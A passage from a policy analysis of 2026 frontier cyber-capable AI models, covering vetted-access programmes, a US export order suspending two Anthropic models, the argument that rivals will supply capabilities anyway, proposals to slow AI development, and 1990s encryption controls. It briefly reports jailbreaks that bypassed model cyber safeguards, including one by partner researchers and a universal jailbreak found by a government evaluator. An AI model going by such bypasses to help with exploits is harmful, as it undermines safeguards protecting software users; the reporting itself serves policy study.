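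Anthropic widened access in October. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers for vetted security professionals. Defense Access covers tasks such as responding to incidents and analysing flaws, including the kind of work that hosted models refused to do for Hugging Face. Anthropic says individual researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for this tier. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards, and existing Glasswing members move to it.

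This addresses much of the complaint about coverage, but it came late. GLM-5.3 had been public since August, so any state able to run it had a tool for finding flaws about two months before most small defenders could apply for access to Anthropic's. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

OpenAI similarly vets security researchers and organisations before giving them more capable models. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's Daybreak programme offered defenders a specialised model called GPT-5.5-Cyber.

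Choosing who gets early access gives a developer commercial power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get access to Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the launch partners, sell security products, so early access may have given them an advantage over excluded rivals. Anthropic also had business reasons to please some of the companies it selected, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services.

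These companies also run or protect a large share of the world's computers, and a neutral panel would probably have admitted many of them. The suspicion is harder to dismiss for the less obvious choices. Anthropic's estimate of how many people an attack could affect is a sensible criterion, but outsiders cannot check how consistently the company applies it. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work. Competition also helps, because a defender whom Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI. But the US government's suspension of Mythos 5 in June showed that neither company can guarantee access.

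### Leaks from admitted organisations

Admitting more defenders also gives a state more ways to get access. Suppose each admitted organisation adds 0.002 per year to the rate at which the state obtains usable access through a stolen password or a disloyal employee. With Commey's rates and a one-year window, the chance of repairing in time falls from 70% with no leaks to 68% with 50 organisations, 64% with 200 and 34% with 2,000.

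The numbers are invented and probably too pessimistic for a hosted model, because the provider can cut off an intruder it notices.

Access tiers can further limit the damage from a stolen account. The Hacker News describes a test of 50 cyber tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. Safeguards blocked every task at the first request for users outside the programme. They blocked 46 tasks for users with Defense Access and none for those with Red Team Access, who completed 34. A spy who stole a small maintainer's account would therefore get much less help than one who stole a professional attack tester's.

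A developer can also share what the model finds without sharing the model. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Security now scans customers' code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Users never exchange messages with the model, so they cannot ask it to plan an attack. But a list of unrepaired flaws is useful to an attacker. The service is meant for code that the customer owns, and ownership is hard to verify because anyone can copy an open-source program and submit it as their own.

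## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government restricted both, and Fable 5 was offline for 18 days. Other capable models stayed on sale throughout, so the episode gives some idea of what a restriction achieves when substitutes already exist.

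### The order and its withdrawal

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for every customer. Its other models kept running.

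Americans lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from other users, even though the order did not forbid them to use it. A company that already verified its users could have complied with much less disruption.

Two weeks later, in a letter of 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

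According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that he set no criteria for doing so and promised Anthropic no notice, hearing or appeal. The order had controlled foreign access, but none of the published conditions limits which foreigners may use Fable 5.

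Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The Commerce Department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that letting foreigners use cloud software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If that advice is right, the department needs new powers from Congress before it can require a licence for access to a hosted model.

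### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them by diversion, according to a Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported in News Times that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Both reports can be correct if Lutnick named a risk without giving evidence for it.

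An administration official gave Axios further reasons in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The official said that another company had claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards, that Anthropic had refused to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the only source for this is one unnamed person.

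Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that it had not gone through an interagency review, which he said the law did not require.

Wanting to strengthen government systems first is an argument for a defender-first window, but 18 days is a very short one. With Commey's illustrative rates, a defender has only an 11% chance of getting its protection running within 18 days and before the state finds a substitute. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the partners who were using it for defensive work, until approved partners got it back in the last few days.

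If a Chinese group did have access to Mythos 5, shutting the model down would have ended that access. Closing the group's accounts would also have ended it, if Anthropic could identify them. An order against all foreign nationals makes more sense if nobody knew which accounts the group was using.

### The dispute over added capability

The bypass came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. With it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the demonstration, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had said in its first statement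 that other public models could find these flaws without a bypass.

On Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks, a bypass like this would score at or near zero because it gives an attacker nothing new. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but others who saw the evidence agreed. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and wrote that they concerned defensive security work, not mass exploitation, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

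This is a better reply to the alarm about the Amazon report than to the concern in Lutnick's letter. A foreign intelligence service that got Mythos 5 without safeguards would have gained much more than those few flaws. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. It also expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, although nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June. The government could reasonably have worried about the next bypass even if this one was harmless.

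But that worry also applied to other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the US government did not order offline. Digital Watch reports in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* that the UK's AISI had found a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

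Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the dangerous capability was unique to one model or also present in others, including open-weight models. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which Rep. Liccardo's office published, they also asked whether the department had tested all the models against the same standard. Officials consider a similar question about foreign products under the foreign availability test, but the rule Lutnick used doesn't require them to compare a model with its substitutes.

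### GPT-5.5 as a domestic substitute

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it expected other companies to take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 about three weeks later.

| AISI test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level tasks, April | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Simulated company network, April | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 |
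| Simulated company network, later test | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Simulated industrial control system, later test | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The two models look equal on the April figures. The next best models, GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%), were far behind on the expert tasks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

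The later results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, for which the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Ten attempts are too few to settle much, since a gap of at least three successes in Mythos Preview's favour would appear about one time in eight even if the two models were equally good at the company network. The control-system result is harder to attribute to chance, because no other model had completed that network.

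Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) resolves much of the disagreement. GPT-5.5 matched an early version of Mythos Preview, but Glasswing partners received a stronger version. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure exploit writing, and estimated that the partners' version was about seven months ahead of the existing trend and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The gap between them is therefore roughly four months of ordinary progress, but it is very uncertain because the estimate of Mythos Preview's lead alone ranges from 3 to 13 months.

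Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in the ability to find flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose in May to 262% above its 2025 level, but those organisations were also spending far more to find them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, whose maintainers had already used several other AI tools.

GPT-5.5 was therefore probably an adequate substitute for finding flaws but a weaker one for exploiting them. Defenders could also obtain it more easily than a hostile state could, because OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version with fewer safeguards.

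### From Anthropic to OpenAI

A government that restricts a model can also restrict its domestic substitutes, but not foreign ones. On 26 June, the day some partners regained access to Mythos 5, OpenAI announced a stronger series of models, GPT-5.6, and at the government's request limited it to a small group of partners whose identities the government knew. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* says the administration would approve customers case by case. Officials reportedly wanted to give US intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments could use the models.

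In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI reports that the best model in the series is competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing while producing about a third as much output. That model would have been an obvious replacement for defenders who had lost Mythos 5. OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and should not become the long-term default.

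The government's request that OpenAI limit the release is documented. The claim that this request followed from the order against Anthropic is an inference, although a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026) makes the same connection. There is also good reason to expect control to spread in this way, because restricting one model achieves very little if an equally capable rival stays on sale. A government must then either restrict the rival too or accept that the first restriction was largely pointless.

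Extending the order to Anthropic's US rivals would delay defenders' access to substitutes more than a state's. Suppose that models from US rivals account for 0.40 of the defenders' substitution rate of 0.70 per year, but only 0.10 of the state's 0.95, because the state has to hide who it is. If the government restricts the rivals as well, and Chinese developers continue as before, the defenders' average wait for a substitute rises from 1.4 years to 3.3, while the state's rises from 1.05 years to 1.2.

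### What each group lost

| Group | Lost | Could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Fable 5 through disguised accounts; Mythos 5 only if they had broken in | Their own models, Chinese open-weight models, and GPT-5.5 through disguised accounts |
| Opportunists | Fable 5 | Every other public model |
| Defenders in the US | Both models, with Mythos 5 returning early for approved organisations | Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, including OpenAI's less restricted version if vetted |
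| Defenders in allied countries | Both models, with Mythos 5 returning later | Much the same as defenders in the US |

The shutdown lasted 18 days, so how fast a state could find a substitute mattered little. At Commey's rate, a state that had none on 12 June had only a 5% chance of finding one by the 30th. The effect on a state therefore depended almost entirely on what it already had, and there is no public evidence on that. A state with nothing better than public Chinese models would have lost access to a superior model, but that model's safeguards blocked most of the work an attacker would want.

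The shutdown may have hurt Chinese developers more than Chinese spies if, as US agencies say, Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was announced 37 days after Fable 5's release, and Fable 5 was offline for about half of that time, so the shutdown would have roughly halved the time Moonshot had to collect data. Nobody has claimed that this was a purpose of the order, and Kimi K3 still came out in July.

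Opportunists probably lost very little. They had never had access to Mythos 5, and Fable 5 was harder to misuse than the models they could still use. This is an inference from the safeguards, because no figures on their behaviour during the shutdown are public.

The loss to American defenders is better documented, mainly through their own complaints. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter that nearly 150 people signed within days. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes their claim that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The signatories also argued that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Chinese models could do what had alarmed the White House. This second claim weakens the first, because models good enough for attackers would also be good enough for much of the defenders' work.

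Both claims can be true if Mythos 5 was better at the hardest tasks. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack, which professional testers can use to prove that the flaw is dangerous. Even for this work, the loss may have been small. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, which implies that partners could still use Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 was only modestly better than that model. Open-source maintainers had about 1,500 reported flaws waiting for a patch in late May, so a pause in finding more would hardly have slowed their repairs. The pause would have mattered more to a company that fixes its own code quickly. Nobody has published an estimate of the repairs that the shutdown delayed.

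The order left defenders with a slightly less useful model after the 18 days ended. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Eight other models could already do what the filter is meant to prevent.

Defenders in allied countries fared worse. It-daily's *U.S. Export Controls on AI Models Escalate* reports that government agencies, banks and companies in Australia, the UK, Canada and New Zealand lost access. The approved organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were American. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to international partners, who therefore went without it for more than 18 days.

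The order's larger effect on allies may be to change whom they trust. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over access a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI. Governments at the G7 discussed a "trusted partners" arrangement for allied access, according to aspicts in *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A Chinese company released its GLM-5.2 model four days into the shutdown, and the company's shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. One share price proves little, but a foreign customer such as a Canadian hospital now had a reason to prefer a model that nobody could switch off. If many foreign customers reason this way, restricting American models strengthens the developers of substitutes.

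### The voluntary review and open weights

The government was already preparing a milder procedure. An executive order of 2 June invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and to agree with officials on trusted partners who get them early. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Officials had until August to write the tests for determining which models count as "covered frontier models", and Spencer Fane notes that these tests are classified.

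The review is probably not voluntary in practice. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that has seen a competitor lose its main product will probably agree to a review.

The review reportedly leaves out open-weight models. This seems backwards, because published weights are the only kind of release a developer cannot take back.

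In the earlier example of an unforeseen harmful use, the expected harm was 0.02 units if the model was hosted and 0.29 if its weights were public. Suppose a 30-day review would catch half of such problems in time to fix them, and that release brings a net benefit of 0.20 a year, so the delay loses 0.016 of benefit. The review then prevents about 0.01 of harm if the model is hosted, which is less than the lost benefit, and 0.14 if the weights are public, which is nearly nine times the lost benefit. If a foreign developer would publish a model with the same problem a year later, reviewing the model with public weights still prevents 0.04.

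One argument against closing the gap is that a 30-day review, though not a ban, could lead to the government influencing who gets a model, as its request to OpenAI shows. That would be more disruptive for an open-weight model, because any partner who received the weights early could leak them. On 24 July more than 25 American companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models, according to SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side*.

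A US review also couldn't reach the Chinese developers who publish the strongest open-weight models, so it would do little to prevent cyber attacks by a capable state. It would be more useful against dangers where novices are the main concern, such as biological weapons, provided that the American model would give them something they couldn't already download.

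## The argument that someone else will supply it anyway

A US review can't reach Chinese developers. If they will publish the same capability a few months later, the argument goes, an American developer has no reason to hold it back. People use this argument against restricting particular models, controlling chip exports, and slowing AI development at all.

People in China make this argument too. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match his own specialist programming within a year but sees no point in slacking off, because other companies' models "would develop all the same". An engineer at a US company could write the same about DeepSeek, and each would be right partly because the other thinks this way.

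The general argument has four premises:

1. Other developers can supply the capability.
2. They will supply it.
3. They will do so soon, so holding back gains very little time.
4. Holding back does not change what they do.

The conclusion that holding back has drawbacks and hardly any benefit depends on all four premises. Suppose an official is 95% sure that others can supply a capability, 80% sure that they would then choose to, 70% sure that they would do so soon, and 70% sure that American restraint would not affect them. The official should be only 37% sure that the whole argument holds. If it fails, restraint has some benefit, but the drawbacks may still outweigh it.

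### Whether others can, will, and will soon

Other developers have built models that find software flaws, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that DeepSeek produced a highly competitive model without the most advanced chips, by managing memory better and training on artificially generated data.

But all these developers were following somebody. A follower knows that the goal can be reached and can often copy some of the earlier work. Their speed in catching up is much weaker evidence that they would soon build something nobody has built yet. The argument depends on that claim when the question is whether to develop a new capability.

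A developer that can supply a capability may also decide not to. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, notes that OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 and has paused its work after safety failures. A developer might also build a model and keep it private. People who say that "someone else will supply it" often go from claiming that China will have a capability to claiming that everyone will. Withholding a model from opportunists would be pointless only if everyone will have the capability.

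A policy of restriction applies to every new model, so even a five-month delay can matter. If a new generation appears every six months and a rival matches each one five months later, the rival lacks the newest generation five-sixths of the time. It always has the previous one, so the policy is useful only if the newest generation can do something important that the previous one can't.

The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he thinks that calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes that one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. A developer that used that time only to sell its existing models would not get this benefit.

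### How rivals respond to controls

Cutting off a rival gives it a reason to build its own supply. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that three years of chip restrictions pushed China to develop cheaper, open and self-sufficient AI, and that the gap with the US narrowed as a result. They see a similar reaction to the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Within days of the order, developers in China, Brazil and Japan were promoting alternatives, including a Japanese model advertised as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

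Large models take more than a few days to train, so the order probably changed how these developers advertised their models, not what they had built. It could have a larger effect on what they build next. The narrowing gap is also weak evidence against chip controls, because Chinese developers were copying US models and finding more efficient methods during the same years, and the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls.

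The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that supports US chip controls, denies that they caused China's drive for self-reliance. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) points out that China began putting billions of dollars into a national chip fund in 2014, while the controls took shape only after 2019. The controls therefore did not start the policy, though they may have led China to spend more on it.

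China's response when the US relaxed the controls is more informative. After the US authorised sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in August 2025, the Chinese state and media warned companies not to rely on US chips, according to FDD. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing also discouraged its developers from buying the better H200, in order to create demand for Chinese chips.

This counts against the view, which Rhodium Group associates with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on US computing power. China seems to want its own supply whether or not the US sells. Critics of controls could reply that a country cut off once has good reason to distrust the next offer. Either way, lifting chip controls now would probably not undo whatever push they gave China to build its own supply. The critics' warning is more useful where foreign customers still depend on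 American suppliers, as many do for hosted AI models.

Both sides also cite smuggling. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and sees it as evidence that restriction moves activity out of sight. FDD replies that a black market with high prices and irregular deliveries shows that the controls work. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the network moved about 5,300 chips. That is far fewer than a leading developer uses for training, but enough to run about 80 copies of Kimi K3. FDD's reply is therefore stronger for training models than for running finished ones.

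### Giving a rival less to copy

American restraint may also slow a rival. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if US companies developed AI more slowly, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil or steal and worse algorithms to steal. In July, Anthropic made a related case for tighter export controls, saying that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

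A control can slow a rival at first and speed it up later. The invented state finds substitutes at a rate of 1.3 per year, so it waits 9.2 months on average. Suppose a control lowers the rate to 1.0 for two years by taking away models to copy, after which the state's investment in its own industry raises the rate to 1.7. For a model that the US restricts today, the average wait rises by about two months, to 11.3 months. For one that it restricts in two years' time, the wait is about two months shorter than it would have been without the control, at 7.1 months. Officials who judge the control by its first two years will therefore overestimate its benefit.

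### Where the customers go

Restriction also affects people who were never its target. Gomes argues that when a government restricts models without offering a supervised alternative, users move to smugglers, foreign providers and their own machines, where nobody can monitor them. Governments could monitor more users by subsidising access to monitored cloud services or by building checks into chips. Gomes accepts that people determined to avoid oversight would still do so.

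Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their staff were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people get around their employers' rules, but the tools were still legal and easy to reach, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a government makes a model hard to get. The evidence on open-weight models is more relevant. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, and argues that restricting American open-weight models would send more developers to Chinese ones without slowing China.

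Some critics would still keep controls. Just Security accepts that limits on chipmaking equipment impose meaningful delays. Chatham House recommends that allies coordinate to limit computing power for training, check who uses cloud services, and check what those users ask hosted models to do, because an adversary would find it harder to get around all three. Graylin and Rosenwasser would keep US models open to the world and regulate them at home. FDD says that controls are meant to raise costs and cause delays, and don't have to be leak-proof. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the delay lasts and what it costs.

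### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei wants AI companies to make their models more capable at a slower pace. His main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors. His plan has three parts: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, agreed limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that the US should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

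Amodei accepts part of the argument that someone else will supply AI anyway. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. Restricting China's access to chips gives democracies more room to slow down.

Suppose the US leads by five months and slows to 80% of its normal pace, while China continues at its normal pace. The lead shrinks by 0.2 months every month and lasts 25 months. If 30% of China's progress comes from copying US models, that part slows too, so China falls to 94% of its former pace and the lead lasts 36 months. If chip controls slow China to 80% as well, the lead lasts indefinitely. The claim that the US must not slow down therefore depends on how much of China's progress relies on US models and on chips that the US can restrict.

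Parrack thinks the US can slow down without falling behind, because its advantage of about nine to one in computing power matters more than a lead of a few months in research. A leading US laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast. The US laboratory could give up some of that speed and still keep pace. But this advantage depends on chip controls continuing to work, and Parrack accepts that the US lead is illusory if China can steal or copy it overnight. Parrack wants to slow down partly to give laboratories time to improve their security.

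*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Another researcher noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models. Both points are accurate and show why China might refuse the plan, though they don't show that the plan is wrong.

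### Joint restraint or exploitation

One country's restraint could lead another to hold back too, or give it a chance to pull ahead. Which is more likely depends on what each country would prefer if it could trust the other. The table gives invented values for one country's result.

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4 | 0 |
| We go ahead | 3 | 1 |

Here each side does best if both hold back and worst if it holds back alone. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and going ahead is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so holding back is better when p is above one half. Each side may go ahead only because it expects the other to, and good evidence that the other will hold back could change its mind.

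If going ahead alone were worth 5 instead of 3, going ahead would be better whatever the rival did. Evidence that the rival was holding back would then only make going ahead more tempting. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, expects restraint to help the rival in this way. Someone who thinks both countries could lose control of advanced AI is more likely to accept the values in the table, because a country gains little by being first to build something it can't control.

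Each side also needs a way to check what the other is doing. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) say that the science of verifying such commitments is still at an early stage. Leicht warns that if a single major developer stays outside an agreement, almost as much risk could remain as before. Beijing has rejected slowing down, but Singer thinks it may reconsider if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

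People also disagree about what the US would have to offer. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the US should use the threat of throttling as leverage for a deal that binds both countries. But leverage works only if the US is willing to ease the pressure in return, and Amodei wants to keep the export controls while the two countries negotiate.

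The two governments have taken small steps. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither agreement limits what developers may build or publish, but a channel for reporting incidents could help each side learn whether the other has seen the same dangers.

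A developer can also limit itself before its rivals do. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). For each model, the wait shortens a five-month lead by at most about a tenth, so a rival can't gain much from it. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a limit that set it back further.

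Rivals may respond differently to a developer that doesn't build a capability than to one that builds it but keeps it from others. A developer that doesn't build it gives up the capability too and leaves rivals nothing to copy, while one that withholds it asks them to accept a disadvantage. Liu sees withholding as a reason to work harder. He writes that he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and gives this as a reason for staying at DeepSeek, which publishes its models. Bauschard makes a similar point about governments: Beijing might see a large American lead as a sign that its time to act is running out.

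### How small steps add up

If three developers are each about to publish a model with the same dangerous capability, each can truthfully say that withholding its own model would prevent nothing, because the other two will publish. But if all three withheld their models, nobody would get the capability from them, so together they would prevent all the harm that publishing would cause.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this kind of reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, 100 bandits each take one bean from each of 100 villagers' plates. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but every plate ends up empty. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to ask what the whole field should do is one answer. It works less well if one of the three developers is certain to publish anyway, because the other two then give something up and achieve a delay at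 best.

The problem gets worse when each release becomes the baseline for the next, as in the "boiling frog" scenario. Suppose the riskiest public model scores 40 on a scale where 100 means a serious danger of catastrophe, and every developer follows a rule that a new model may score at most 5 points above the riskiest public model. Four developers take turns releasing models, three each per year. If every release goes to the limit, the score reaches 100 after a year without anyone breaking the rule. If all four had started at 40 and each had measured its steps from its own last model, they would have reached only 55.

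The standard can rise but can't easily fall, because a dangerous open-weight model stays in the comparison permanently. A hosted model stops counting as a substitute if its provider withdraws it.

Measurement errors also raise the standard. Suppose ten public models all have a true risk of 50, and tests of each one are typically off by 5 points in either direction. The highest of the ten results will average about 58. A developer that compares its model with the highest result could publish a model with a true risk of 57 and believe it had added no risk.

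An absolute limit, as Wallace and colleagues recommend, would keep the accepted level of risk from rising with each new model. Comparing a model with the latest substitutes would still help show what withholding it would achieve. Developers and governments can use the limit to judge when the whole field has become too dangerous and needs a joint response.

### Rivals' releases in company safety policies

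Several companies have written the argument into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to lower its own safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

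The last condition slows the weakening of safeguards across companies but doesn't stop it. If a rival's safeguards block 60% of harmful requests, OpenAI could reduce its own block rate from 95% to 65%. Another company with the same rule could then reduce its rate to 66% and cite both OpenAI and the rival.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar exception. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already passed a dangerous threshold, its own contribution to the risk would be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing rapidly. The 14-day wait announced in November is also a unilateral commitment,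 though a much smaller one.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework says the company's adoption of the safety measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month reserved its most serious category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under that wording, a dangerous model could leave the category if someone else published an equivalent.

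These policies change often. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%, so a competitor that skips it can charge less. Exceptions for rivals' behaviour therefore matter most when safety measures are expensive.

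### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Governments have heard this argument about earlier technologies. For most of the 1990s, the US restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Companies commonly sold foreign customers a weakened "export-grade" version with 40-bit keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, so a computer testing a million per second can try them all in 13 days, and a hundred of these computers can do it in about three hours. Trying every possible 128-bit key, the length sold to Americans, would take about 300 trillion trillion times as long.

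In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University and the company NAI Labs reported that they had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the US, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Other suppliers were already providing the capability. In January 2000 the US removed most of the restrictions on ordinary commercial products.

The count doesn't show that the restrictions had no effect. Many people abroad used whatever encryption came with their American web browser and never looked for something better. A foreign intelligence service or a careful bank could easily find a strong product, so the restrictions mostly weakened the protection of people who weren't trying to avoid them.

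The export controls on encryption also did unintended damage. Software makers kept support for export-grade encryption long after the law changed, and in 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit it. In one, called FREAK, an attacker positioned between a browser and a website alters the browser's opening message so that it appears to ask for export-grade encryption. More than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates would respond with a weak key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug. Researchers could break the key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing power. The attacker could then read and change the traffic.

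The second attack, Logjam, exploited a different method of agreeing on keys. It initially affected 8.4% of the million most popular websites. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same large prime number, so after about a week of calculations on it, researchers could break individual connections in around a minute. Americans were as exposed as anyone else, although the weak keys had been meant for foreigners.

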